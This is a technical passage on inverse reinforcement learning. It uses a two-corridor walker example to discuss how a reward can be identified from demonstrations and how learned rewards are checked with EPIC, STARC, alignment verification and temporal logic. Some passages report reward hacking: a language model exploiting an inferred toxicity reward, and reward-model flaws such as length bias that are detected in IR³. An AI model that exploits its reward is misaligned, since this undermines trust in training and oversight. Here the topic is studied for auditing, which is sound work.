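This method can separate indifference from preference without a model of how the expert breaks ties. It cannot prove that b is exactly 0, but it can show that b is too small to justify any detour that matters. However, it assumes the expert never makes a mistake. If a distracted expert with b = 0 refuses the first offer, the search permanently discards every value below 1.5. Repeating each offer a few times would help guard against this.

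The offer may also change what the expert knows. A commuter who has never heard of the right corridor learns about it from the bonus. Their response can then help show what they want, but it no longer explains the original ten runs.

Most learners can't choose their tasks so freely. In a second version, tasks arrive in any order, the learner proposes a policy for each, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains the plausible values of θ, and acts as if the value at its centre were correct. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws a new, smaller one around the rest. With d unknown weights between −1 and 1, it needs at most

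2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε)

corrections, however many tasks it faces. For ten weights and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. Amin, Jiang and Singh also prove that the worst case requires at least on the order of d · log(1/ε).

Here, the person corrects the learner only when its policy is worse than the expert's, not when it is merely different. If b is 0 and the robot goes right in the original building, the person has nothing to correct, even though the expert usually goes left. But a robot that wrongly believes b = 2 also needs no correction there. It learns of its mistake only when it gets a task in which the left corridor is worse, so the method limits the number of mistakes but doesn't guarantee finding θ.

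Offering a bonus for a corridor cannot show how much the person values reaching the goal, because every route in the building ends there. To find that out, the learner would need a task in which the person could give up before reaching the goal.

### Assuming that the reward depends only on the state

If the learner can't vary the environment, it can restrict the form of the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that their method, AIRL, recovers the true reward up to a constant if training succeeds, the true reward depends only on the state, each action has one certain outcome, and the environment is what they call decomposable.

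The last condition is that the environment is decomposable, meaning that chains of links connect all its states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state.

The two corridors fail this test if the walker can only move forward. Their first squares are linked because both are one step from the entrance. But the walker can reach the second square on the left only from the first, so that second square is not linked to any other state. A learner could therefore add a point to the first square and subtract a point from the second (1/γ points with discounting) without changing the expert's behaviour. If the walker can also stand still, each square is linked to the next, and the environment passes.

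Cao and colleagues criticise the original theorem for not stating precisely what role the choice of actions plays. Links alone are not enough. If a task has only one action, which can lead to any state, all the states are linked, but the observer learns nothing because the expert never makes a choice. The corrected version requires either that outcomes are certain or that each state offers enough different actions to separate its possible next states. The reward is then identifiable if and only if all the states are linked.

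An observed policy may also not fit any state-only reward. If a person avoids a heavy door because opening it takes effort, their reward depends on the action, and a state-only learner might wrongly assign a low reward to the room behind the door.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is, in one sense, as informative as observing a second expert. According to the paper on multiple experts, a state-only reward can be identified from one expert under the same condition that allows a general reward to be identified from two experts who act in the same environment but have different discount factors.

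A deadline can also help identify the reward. If the reward for each state and action doesn't change over time, the expert's behaviour near the deadline shows what matters immediately, and earlier behaviour shows what matters later. Cao and colleagues prove that this behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if the learner knows the reward at the deadline and the possible routes through the environment are varied enough. In an example with three states, seven steps suffice.

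None of these assumptions would let the learner detect the habit in the corridor example. They remove the ambiguity about when a reward arrives, but they still rely on soft optimality, so the learner has to explain a nine-to-one split by giving the left corridor a higher reward.

### Learning from people who are not optimal

A worse demonstrator can help if the learner knows how much worse that demonstrator can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal expert with others whose return is at most a known amount ξ below the optimal expert's.

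Suppose the optimal expert always goes left, so b is at least 0. A second walker always goes right, and a supervisor knows that this loses at most 0.5 points. Then b is between 0 and 0.5. If the second walker goes right only one time in ten, the average loss is b/10, and the same 0.5-point limit shows only that b is at most 5. If the second walker always goes left too, the learner finds out nothing more about b. Suboptimal demonstrators are therefore most useful when they behave very differently from the expert and lose very little.

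Poiani and colleagues prove that adding other experts to the optimal one never reduces the data needed to estimate the feasible set. It can greatly increase the amount needed if the other experts vary their actions, because the learner also has to estimate how likely they are to take each action.

The bigger difficulty is obtaining ξ. A racing team can measure how much slower its test driver is, but nobody can measure how much the right-hand walker loses without already knowing something about b. In the walker example, knowing that the loss is at most 0.5 is the same as knowing that b is at most 0.5.

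Kim and colleagues show that the learner can narrow down the reward even if no demonstrator is optimal, provided it has a limit on how far each one falls short. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. If one walker always goes left, another always goes right, and each falls short by at most 0.5, then b is between −0.5 and 0.5. This doesn't require identifying which walker, if either, is optimal.

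Two proven guarantees apply to the remaining rewards. The first is strong when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The second holds even if every demonstrator is poor, as long as their limits together rule out each seriously wrong reward.

They tested the second case on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall fell only slightly, from 0.564 to 0.550.

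In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made incorrect calls to the others. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from their demonstrations how to score answers. It scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 63.7% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% a constant reward would achieve, because it learned to reward the demonstrators' common mistakes.

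Like habits, these mistakes recur often and reveal little about the goal. The limits on shortfall stop the learner from treating frequency as value. But they can't establish that b is exactly 0 unless someone already knows that both routes lose nothing.

### Asking the expert what matters

A person can also resolve some of the ambiguity by answering a question. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has watched someone carry coffee past a laptop at varying distances. That person may not care about the distance, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

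They give each feature i of the task, such as distance to the laptop, a weight θᵢ for how much it matters and a number βᵢ for how carefully the person attended to it. The probability of a movement τ is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …),

where φᵢ(τ) measures the feature. Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour. A weight of 2 with attention of 0.1 therefore predicts the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.2 with full attention, and when attention is zero, every weight fits equally well.

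The robot looks for features that vary more across the expert's demonstrations than across simulated ones that optimise those features. It then tells the expert which feature it is unsure about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it assumes the expert paid close attention to that feature in the new demonstrations and little attention to it in the old ones.

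In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then requested up to five more. Asking about the features it had detected generally recovered the reward better than asking about random ones, although the advantage varied when the demonstrations neglected two features. The method also worked when the researchers added four irrelevant objects and used a language model to filter them out.

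Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, explanations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average. Asking for more demonstrations without an explanation worsened it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first worsened it by 0.016. The advantage of explanations was statistically significant but small, and it includes the effect of giving the named feature more weight.

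The study also didn't test real indifference. The researchers told participants that all four features mattered, and the explanation always named the right one. The results are good evidence that an explanation directs people's attention, but they don't show that the method can recognise when someone doesn't care about a feature.

The robot can mistake a habit for a goal, because it treats a feature that varies little as one the person is deliberately optimising. An expert who always goes left shows no variation, so the robot would have no reason to ask about the corridors. A direct question, such as whether the expert would walk an extra step to stay on the left, would be more useful, assuming people can predict their own choices.

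### Inferring intent from common sense

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the person's intent instead of asking a question. The model compares descriptions of the person's demonstrations with descriptions of ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as those of a shortest-path planner, and infers the intent that explains the difference. If someone packs a paintbrush, the intent might be "pack art supplies".

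When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the language model decides whether clay serves the same purpose as a paintbrush. If it does, the robot scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush, without changing the learned reward.

Tests of GIFT on four simulated table-top tasks used more than 50 objects absent from training. They measured how often the reward picked the movement the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods compared objects by appearance, by name, or with a language model that was not given the intent. Comparing names, for example, confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush. GIFT also chose suitable new objects in two tasks with a real robot arm.

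A language model's guess about the expert's intent is useful evidence about which features of a task usually matter to people, but weaker evidence about one person's habit. If the shortest-path planner uses both corridors and the expert uses only the left, the model may well describe the difference as a preference for the left, or it may guess that the expert just wants to reach the goal. The ten runs are the same under either explanation, so the model's answer would come from what people are usually like. Amin, Dennler and Bobu acknowledge that the inferred intent can be too broad or too narrow, and that the system doesn't yet estimate its confidence or decline to answer.

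*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer goals from behaviour, using demonstrations paired with the rewards behind them. The model can therefore learn from people who make mistakes or exaggerate a movement to communicate. The paper proves that, with enough data and under mild assumptions, this method gives the best possible estimate of the reward from the behaviour. In simulated manipulation tasks, it inferred rewards from many kinds of suboptimal demonstration.

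Suppose that among training cases with a nine-to-one split, 80% have b = 0 and 20% have b = 2. The average is 0.4, so a robot trained on that estimate would take the right corridor when the left is a step longer. That choice is sensible for the group as a whole but wrong for the cases with b = 2, and the method cannot identify those cases if all the records are identical.

### Which evidence settles b?

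Only the first two rows of the table test what the expert would give up to stay on the left.

| Added evidence | What it shows about b | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A longer left corridor | Whether b is above or below the added cost | The expert knows both routes and the learner knows the step cost |
| A series of bonuses | The value of b, to any chosen accuracy | The expert makes no mistakes and wants the bonus |
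| A second discount factor | Nothing, because the routes stay tied | Soft optimality |
| A state-only reward | Nothing about habit | Soft optimality |
| Suboptimal demonstrators | A range for b | Someone knows how much they lose |
| A targeted explanation | Possibly whether the expert cares, if the robot asks | The expert then attends to the named feature |
| GIFT | A guess at the expert's reason | The expert is like most people |
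| Supervised reward inference | A best estimate for people with the same record | The training examples resemble the expert |

### Can behaviour ever separate goals from planning?

All of these methods assume something about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that evidence from behaviour can never replace that assumption, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

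They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π. At least three explanations always fit it:

- The planner is perfect, and the reward gives a point for doing whatever the person does.
- The planner always chooses the worst action, and the reward is the negative of the first one.
- The planner ignores the reward and produces the person's behaviour anyway, so the reward could be anything.

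The last explanation is an extreme form of habit. All three explanations make the same predictions in every building, so no further experiment can eliminate any of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three explanations needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is nearly as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation we want is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes.

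Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that this argument may prove too much. One could also divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, such as a "law" that lists every event, yet scientists still use simplicity to find laws. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that simplicity is useless, but it doesn't show that the simplest account of a person's behaviour would separate goals from mistakes in a way that person would accept.

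Another reply is to accept the conclusion and add an assumption about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that such assumptions are necessary. In the corridor example, the known step cost and goal reward already supply much of that assumption. Given these rewards, a walker who always chose the worst action would not keep reaching the goal in three steps, so the second explanation fails. The bonus experiment also depends on assuming that the expert wants the bonus and weighs it against b.

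A third option is to learn the planner from tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated demonstrators who had biases such as short-sightedness. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used as the planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed this benefit. *Supervised Reward Inference* does not need a separate planner, but it still needs examples with known rewards. If researchers create these by telling people which goal to pursue, the model learns how people act on instructions, and their habits may be different when they pursue their own goals.

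## How is a learned reward checked against the requirements of the task?

Anyone testing a learned reward can reject a robot that does the task well (a false rejection) or accept a reward that works only by accident (a false acceptance).

Suppose an engineer tests three robots from the two-corridor example. The engineer counts how often each robot's choice matches the expert's in the ten recorded runs. The engineer then counts how often each robot takes a shortest route, first in the original building and again after a builder adds one step to the left corridor.

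| Robot | Matches the expert | Shortest route, original building | Shortest route, longer left corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, with the tie settled to the right | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| b = 2, hence always left | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| A copy of the nine-to-one split | 82% | 100% | 10% |

Ranking the robots by how closely their choices match the expert's almost reverses the correct order. The only robot that can handle the longer corridor comes last, and even a perfect copy of the expert scores below a robot that always goes left. Measuring success in the original building avoids wrongly rejecting the robot that can handle the longer corridor, but it accepts all three robots and would also accept b = 100.

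### Retraining a policy on the reward

The usual check is to train a new policy on the learned reward and see how well it does the task. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes how this check can pass a wrong reward or reject a correct one. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The new policy still goes to A, so the reward passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's last choice. A correct reward is rejected when the training algorithm fails to find a good policy for it.

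Testing a learned reward in altered settings catches some false acceptances, but only if the alteration exposes the reward's error. If the builder lengthens the right corridor instead of the left, the robot with b = 2 still chooses correctly.

Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a maze where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.19. AIRL learned two rewards and fitted a policy alongside each, and these policies did about as well, scoring −5.43 and −5.05. But new policies trained on the two learned rewards in the same maze scored −27.3 and −30.7, a failure that testing only the fitted policies would not have revealed.

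The researchers then moved the wall so that a policy for the old maze would run straight into it. In the new maze, training on the true reward gave −6.59, while training on a reward learned from preference comparisons gave −5.04. No reward can be more correct than the true one, so the difference must come from the training. The result of a retraining test always depends on both the quality of the reward and the quality of the training.

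### Comparing the reward with a reference

If the true reward is available, the engineer can compare the learned reward with it directly, without training a policy, but subtracting one from the other isn't enough. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that doubling a reward can change its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders.

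EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the method that Gleave and colleagues proposed, removes the harmless differences first. It replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are states and an action drawn at random. If someone has shifted reward between the present and the future, the shift appears in the random terms with the opposite sign and cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences in scale.

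In the corridor example, the reward depends only on the square the walker enters, so the adjustment only subtracts an average. Over the steps of a walker who chooses a corridor by coin toss at the entrance, the rewards with b = 0 and b = 2 have a correlation of 0.988 and a distance of 0.08. Despite this small distance, b = 2 sends the robot the wrong way once the left corridor is a step longer. The distance is small because the goal reward dominates the correlation, even though the walker receives it on every route.

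A theorem limits how much a policy that is optimal for one reward can lose under the other:

loss ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward and K grows when the coverage distribution neglects steps that the two optimal policies take. With γ = 0.9, the distance of 0.08 gives 12.5 before we multiply by K and ‖R‖, which are both above 1 here. The guarantee therefore allows a loss larger than the whole task is worth. It is useful mainly as a promise that the loss disappears as the distance approaches zero, and it holds even in environments that nobody has tested.

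The maze experiment shows how well EPIC predicted the results of retraining, and how it can fail. The distances from the true reward are given first for steps from a random policy, then for a mixture of random and expert steps.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, mixed steps | Retrained score, original maze | Retrained score, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
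| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Random steps rarely reach that spot, so Mirage looks almost perfect. Over the expert's steps alone, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005. Demonstrations are therefore a poor choice of coverage distribution, since they leave out the places where a learned reward is most likely to be wrong.

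STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) also uses the transition probabilities. In one version, it replaces the reward for each action with the action's advantage over a fixed policy π, which is how much more reward the agent gets on average by taking that action once and then following π than by following π from the start. It does this for both of the rewards being compared, rescales the results to a standard size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, and that any other measure with both bounds must agree with it up to constant factors. They also prove that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret.

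In this example, π chooses left or right by a coin toss, and the distance is halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. When the left corridor is longer, the true reward gives left an advantage of −0.5 and right +0.5. A reward with b = 2 gives the reverse, so its distance from the true reward is 1. A reward with b = 0.5 gives −0.25 and +0.25, which match the true values after rescaling, so its distance is 0. The goal reward adds nothing to either advantage, so it no longer hides the mistake.

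In the original building, the true reward gives both corridors an advantage of zero, and every other value of b is at distance 0.5 from it, whether b is 2 or 0.001. Swapping the true and learned rewards doesn't change the distance. But learning b = 2 when the truth is 0 loses no points, while learning b = 0 when the truth is 2 can lose two. An engineer who wants to know whether a policy is acceptable needs a measure that distinguishes these cases.

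Both methods need a reference reward, which rarely exists outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in from a large set of human judgements. EPIC distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so if a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in and the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. They also suggest comparing rewards from different methods and putting more trust in large clusters. This helps if the methods make different mistakes, but ten algorithms that all assume soft optimality would give the same wrong answer, b = 2.20, for the nine-to-one record.

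### Auditing rewards inferred from language models

Language models are good test cases because researchers can train a model on a known reward, infer a reward from its behaviour and compare the two. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained small models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They paired each trained model's continuation of a prompt with one from the untrained model, then used Bayesian IRL to infer which features of the text the training had rewarded.

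They fed in the pairs over five rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one. To check each round's result, they retrained the original model on the average inferred reward. The model learned to exploit the reward from round one. Its text drifted off topic, repeated itself and broke off, and it was more toxic than models trained on later rewards. The rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

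Accuracy on held-out pairs gave little indication of how wide the range of plausible rewards was. Inferring the reward over several rounds left a far narrower range than inferring it in a single round, but accuracy was similar. Bou and colleagues therefore recommend narrowing the range before using a reward for training.

A narrow range doesn't show that the reward is right. A thousand nine-to-one runs through the corridors gave a precise but wrong estimate of b. The audit also flagged unusual inputs, because the uncertainty in the reward rose almost in step with distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.989). Much of this is expected when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because extreme feature values magnify any uncertainty in the weights.

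A different problem arises when the expert has learned the wrong thing. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed rewards from models trained on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. The two also shared 89 to 93% of their top-scoring tenth of responses, the kind that training pushes a model towards. But reward models have flaws, such as favouring long answers, and a comparison with the expert would count reproducing those flaws as success.

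Beigi and colleagues therefore add a check that doesn't use the expert as the standard. They split the reconstructed reward into many small contributions from features of the text, then look for features whose contributions are unusually large in responses known to exploit the reward. For the bias towards length, they found 22 such features, which a language model summarised as elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

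The flagged features ranked an exploiting response above an honest one 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 58 to 79% for the original reward or simple rules such as length. Training against these features cut one model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so someone must already know what the fault looks like.

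Robotics researchers have started to train auditors, which check a reward model's scores, on the outcomes of robots' actions. In *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a reward model scores imagined videos of what a robot might do. A separate auditor learns to recognise overestimates by training on cases where the reward model gave a high score but the robot did badly when it carried out the actions. This works where trying an action takes few resources and failure does no damage.

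### Testing a robot with questions

Instead of measuring how far apart two rewards are, a tester can ask whether the robot will do well enough by the human's reward. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call a policy π ε-aligned if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε,

where V* is the best possible return under the human's reward and V^π is the return of the robot's policy under the same reward. If the human's b is 2, a robot that goes right falls two points short, so it is 2-aligned but not 1-aligned. If the human's b is 0, either route gives exact alignment.

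Suppose the robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward. It is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. Unlike EPIC and STARC, this condition is asymmetric. A robot with b = 2 always goes left, which is optimal for a human with b = 0. But a robot with b = 0 may go either way, and going right is not optimal for a human with b = 2. Always going left is optimal under both rewards, so a reward can explain the human's behaviour and still not meet the condition.

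To rule out such cases, Brown and colleagues require the robot's reward to rank every action the human considers optimal strictly above every action the human considers worse. Each comparison is an inequality in the robot's reward weights. For a human with b = 2 in the original building, the robot passes if its b is above 0. For a human with b = 0, neither corridor is worse, so there is no inequality to check. After the builder adds a step on the left, the robot passes if its b is below 1, so the robot with b = 2 fails.

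The tester can obtain the information in several ways if the reward is a weighted sum of k features that the human and robot share:

- One question is enough if the robot can report its reward weights.
- At most k questions are enough if it can report the reward for particular states.
- Questions about its state values and Q-values also reveal the weights, but the tester may need several for each feature.
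- Questions about which of two routes it prefers each test one inequality.

A tester who can only watch a robot's actions can't prove that it is exactly aligned, because a robot that chooses well once may choose differently the next time it is in the same state. Brown and colleagues tried three action-only tests, each with a different way of picking informative states. In all three, the robot passes if its action is optimal under the human's reward, even if the expert would have taken another. In randomly generated grids, tests based on weights or preferences were always correct. The most accurate action test was nearly perfect, while the shortest passed misaligned robots more often.

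These experiments assume that the human can write down a reward. In a driving simulation, the researchers instead built the test from answers about which of two drives was better. With simulated answers, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one kept only six of the 100 questions. In a pilot with real people's answers, accuracy fell to 72%. That is too low for a safety test and suggests that inconsistent human answers are a bigger obstacle than the number of questions.

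Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough to determine whether a robot is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and reward. This takes less testing than learning the robot's reward, which takes more questions as the accepted error shrinks. However, the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do there. The proof also assumes that the robot is rational, but a neural network trained on a reward only approximates an optimal policy.

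### Writing requirements in temporal logic

A requirement can also be a statement that is simply true or false of a run. Temporal logic adds words about time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". For the corridor task, an engineer might write

F[0,3] goal ∧ G ¬wet,

which means "reach the goal within three steps, and never enter a wet cell" (∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not"). In the original building, with dry floors, the formula is true of both routes. After the builder adds a step on the left, it is true only of the right-hand route. The expert's habit doesn't appear in it.

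Formulas can also describe order and memory. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must visit a drying tile before charging. A reward that depends only on the current tile can't express this, because the charging tile is acceptable only when the robot is dry. An engineer could add "is wet" to the state, but the number of states grows exponentially with the amount of history to remember.

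They also show a false acceptance in the simpler task without water. Maximum-entropy IRL learned a reward under which the robot avoided the lava and reached a charger. When the researchers removed one charging tile and left the reward unchanged, the best-scoring route went through the lava. The learned reward had made lava unattractive only relative to the old route to the charger, whereas G ¬lava forbids it wherever the chargers are.

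### Inferring the requirements from demonstrations

If nobody has written the formula, a learner can try to find it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues choose from a list of candidates the one that random behaviour would be least likely to satisfy as often as the demonstrations do. If a share p of n demonstrations satisfies a candidate, and random actions would satisfy it with probability q, its posterior weight is proportional to

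exp(n · [p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]),

provided that p is at least q.

Suppose random steps reach the goal in time in 20% of runs, half of them through the left corridor. If all ten demonstrations go left, "reach the goal" has a weight of 5¹⁰ and "reach the goal through the left corridor" has a weight of 10¹⁰, which is 1,024 times as much. If nine go left and one goes right, the left-corridor requirement is still 4.4 times as probable, because the formula counts the run to the right as a failed attempt. In both cases the habit is learned as a requirement, which is worse than an inflated b in one respect, because no saving in steps can outweigh a strict rule.

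In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), Shah, Kamath and colleagues aim to recognise acceptable executions, including ones that were not demonstrated. They build formulas from three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must complete, and the order of the subtasks. The inferred formulas were over 90% similar to the true ones in a simulated task and in setting a real dinner table.

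Their method also favours detailed formulas. Each extra clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula, so ten left runs again favour an unnecessary "use the left corridor" clause by a factor of 1,024, before any prior against it. But a formula receives only a tiny likelihood if an acceptable demonstration violates it, so one run to the right, labelled acceptable, nearly eliminates the clause. The label lets the learner treat that run as a valid alternative rather than a mistake.

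A preference for short formulas has the opposite weakness. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) presents a method that learns a formula together with the cost the demonstrator is trying to keep low. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations. Ten runs that go left are consistent with "reach the goal" at a cost of one point per step, so the method would leave out the habit of going left. If the expert had been avoiding a wet floor on the right, the method would also leave out "never enter a wet cell", because the shorter formula fits those runs equally well.

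An inferred formula is easier to read than a reward network, but it doesn't settle what the demonstrations left open. Readability still helps in practice, because an engineer who sees "through the left corridor" in a list of requirements can ask the expert about it and cross it out if it isn't needed.

### Using written requirements to score demonstrations

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, grade demonstrations against requirements that a person has written. Signal temporal logic shows whether each run meets a requirement and by what margin. If the requirement is to stay more than 0.5 metres from a wet patch and the closest approach is 0.8 metres, the margin is 0.3 metres. A negative margin means the run broke the requirement.

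The user marks each requirement as hard, such as a safety limit, or soft, such as speed. The method adds up the margins by which each demonstration meets or misses the requirements, giving more weight to the hard ones, and ranks the demonstrations by the total. A demonstration that meets every requirement gets a reward that rises along its path. One that breaks a hard requirement gets a penalty only in the states where it did so. For example, if one path reaches the goal within nine steps but crosses a forbidden cell, and another reaches it safely, the learner can learn from the second path how to reach the goal and from the first to avoid that cell.

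During training, the method also adds the margins for the hard requirements to the learner's reward and ends a run as soon as the learner breaks a hard requirement or reaches the goal. It outperformed maximum causal entropy IRL in grid worlds and standard control tasks. It needed only a few demonstrations, and these could be imperfect.

The basic reward still covers only states that appear in a demonstration. If all ten runs go left, the squares on the left earn a reward and those on the right earn none, so the learner goes left too. That is acceptable in the original building, but a route no expert has shown earns no reward for meeting the soft requirements.

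In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) grade the learner's own runs and update the reward as the learner explores. A good run should satisfy the requirements by large margins overall without sacrificing one requirement to another, so they maximise the sum of the margins minus λ times the sum of the differences between every pair. With λ = 0.5, a run with margins of 3, 0 and 1 scores 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, while a run with margins of 2, 1 and 1 scores 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.

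The learner can then improve on the demonstrations. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it needed far fewer demonstrations than earlier methods. This approach is better suited to a task with several optima, because the policy is ultimately judged against the list of requirements, and the demonstrations are only a starting point for the search. But a policy that does well in test runs may still break a hard requirement in a rare case.

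### Model checking with counterexamples

Model checking can cover the rare cases too. Given the transition probabilities and a policy, a model checker calculates the probability that a run satisfies a formula, without sampling runs. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, combine it with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. A typical requirement is that the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps must stay below a limit p*. Their loop has four steps:

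1. Compute the best policy for the current reward weights.
2. Calculate its probability of entering an unsafe cell.
3. If the probability is within the limit, add the policy to a list of safe candidates. If not, produce a counterexample, which is a smallest possible set of unsafe paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.
4. Choose new weights that favour the expert over the safe candidates, and the safe candidates over the counterexamples. Then return to step 1.

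If the total probability of unsafe paths must not exceed 20%, and the three most likely ones have probabilities of 12%, 7% and 3%, those three form a counterexample because they add up to 22%. Counterexamples show the learner failures that a careful expert would never demonstrate.

The main example is an 8×8 grid in which one move in five goes in a random direction. The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell in 24.6% of runs, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations does. Even ten runs in a row would all be safe only about 6% of the time, so the demonstrations must have been selected for success. People who teach by example often select demonstrations this way, which removes the evidence that some cells are dangerous.

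Ordinary feature matching learned a reward that favoured the goal but did not distinguish unsafe cells from others nearby. Its policy entered an unsafe cell with a probability of 82.6%. When the new loop limited this probability to 20%, its policy reached 19.0%, and with a limit of 5% it reached 4.2%. Both of the new loop's policies are safer than the expert, which is possible only because the safety requirement comes from outside the demonstrations.

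Matching the expert's features can't guarantee safety, because it matches only their averages. In the earlier obstacle example, a car that drove straight into the obstacle matched the expert's average position exactly. A safety requirement concerns the probability of ever crashing, which the average doesn't determine.

The guarantee holds only if the transition probabilities are right and there are few enough states to analyse. There may be no policy that is both safe enough and close to the expert, in which case Zhou and Li put safety first and stay as close to the expert as they can. The checker tests a policy only against the formula it is given, so a policy with a 4.2% risk of entering a marked cell could still enter a dangerous cell that nobody had marked.

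### If someone can write the requirements, why infer a reward?

For some tasks, someone who can state exactly what counts as success is right to train a robot on that statement and ignore the expert's reward. For example, a proof checker accepts every valid proof, so inferring a reward from a student's favourite methods could only add the student's habits to the checker's criterion. The same is true of the corridor task if all that matters is reaching the goal by a shortest route.

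Most written requirements are incomplete, though, and it is much easier to list some unacceptable outcomes than to score every acceptable one. A passenger can write that a car must reach the station and never hit anyone, but few people could specify how hard it should brake or how much room it should leave a cyclist. Puranic and colleagues argue that even partial requirements make demonstrations more useful, because the requirements show which demonstrations to trust. Demonstrations can then supply the unwritten preferences, such as how hard to brake.

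Partial requirements are especially helpful when there are several optima. If the right corridor has a wet floor and all ten runs go left, b = 0 still fits the runs but would let the robot walk through the water. The rule "never enter a wet cell" excludes the right corridor without the engineer needing to know b.

But suppose the right corridor passes a ward where patients are asleep, and nobody has written a rule about noise. Both routes then meet the written requirements, and the expert's steady preference for the left is the only hint of a problem with the right corridor. Following that preference has no drawback in the original building. So when the requirements may be incomplete, it is reasonable to keep to the demonstrated route unless it breaks a known requirement.

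How well this works depends on how the engineer words the requirements. If the robot must reach the goal within three steps, it switches to the right when the left corridor grows to four steps, as the expert in the running example would. If the robot is allowed four steps, it keeps going left and takes one more step than the expert.
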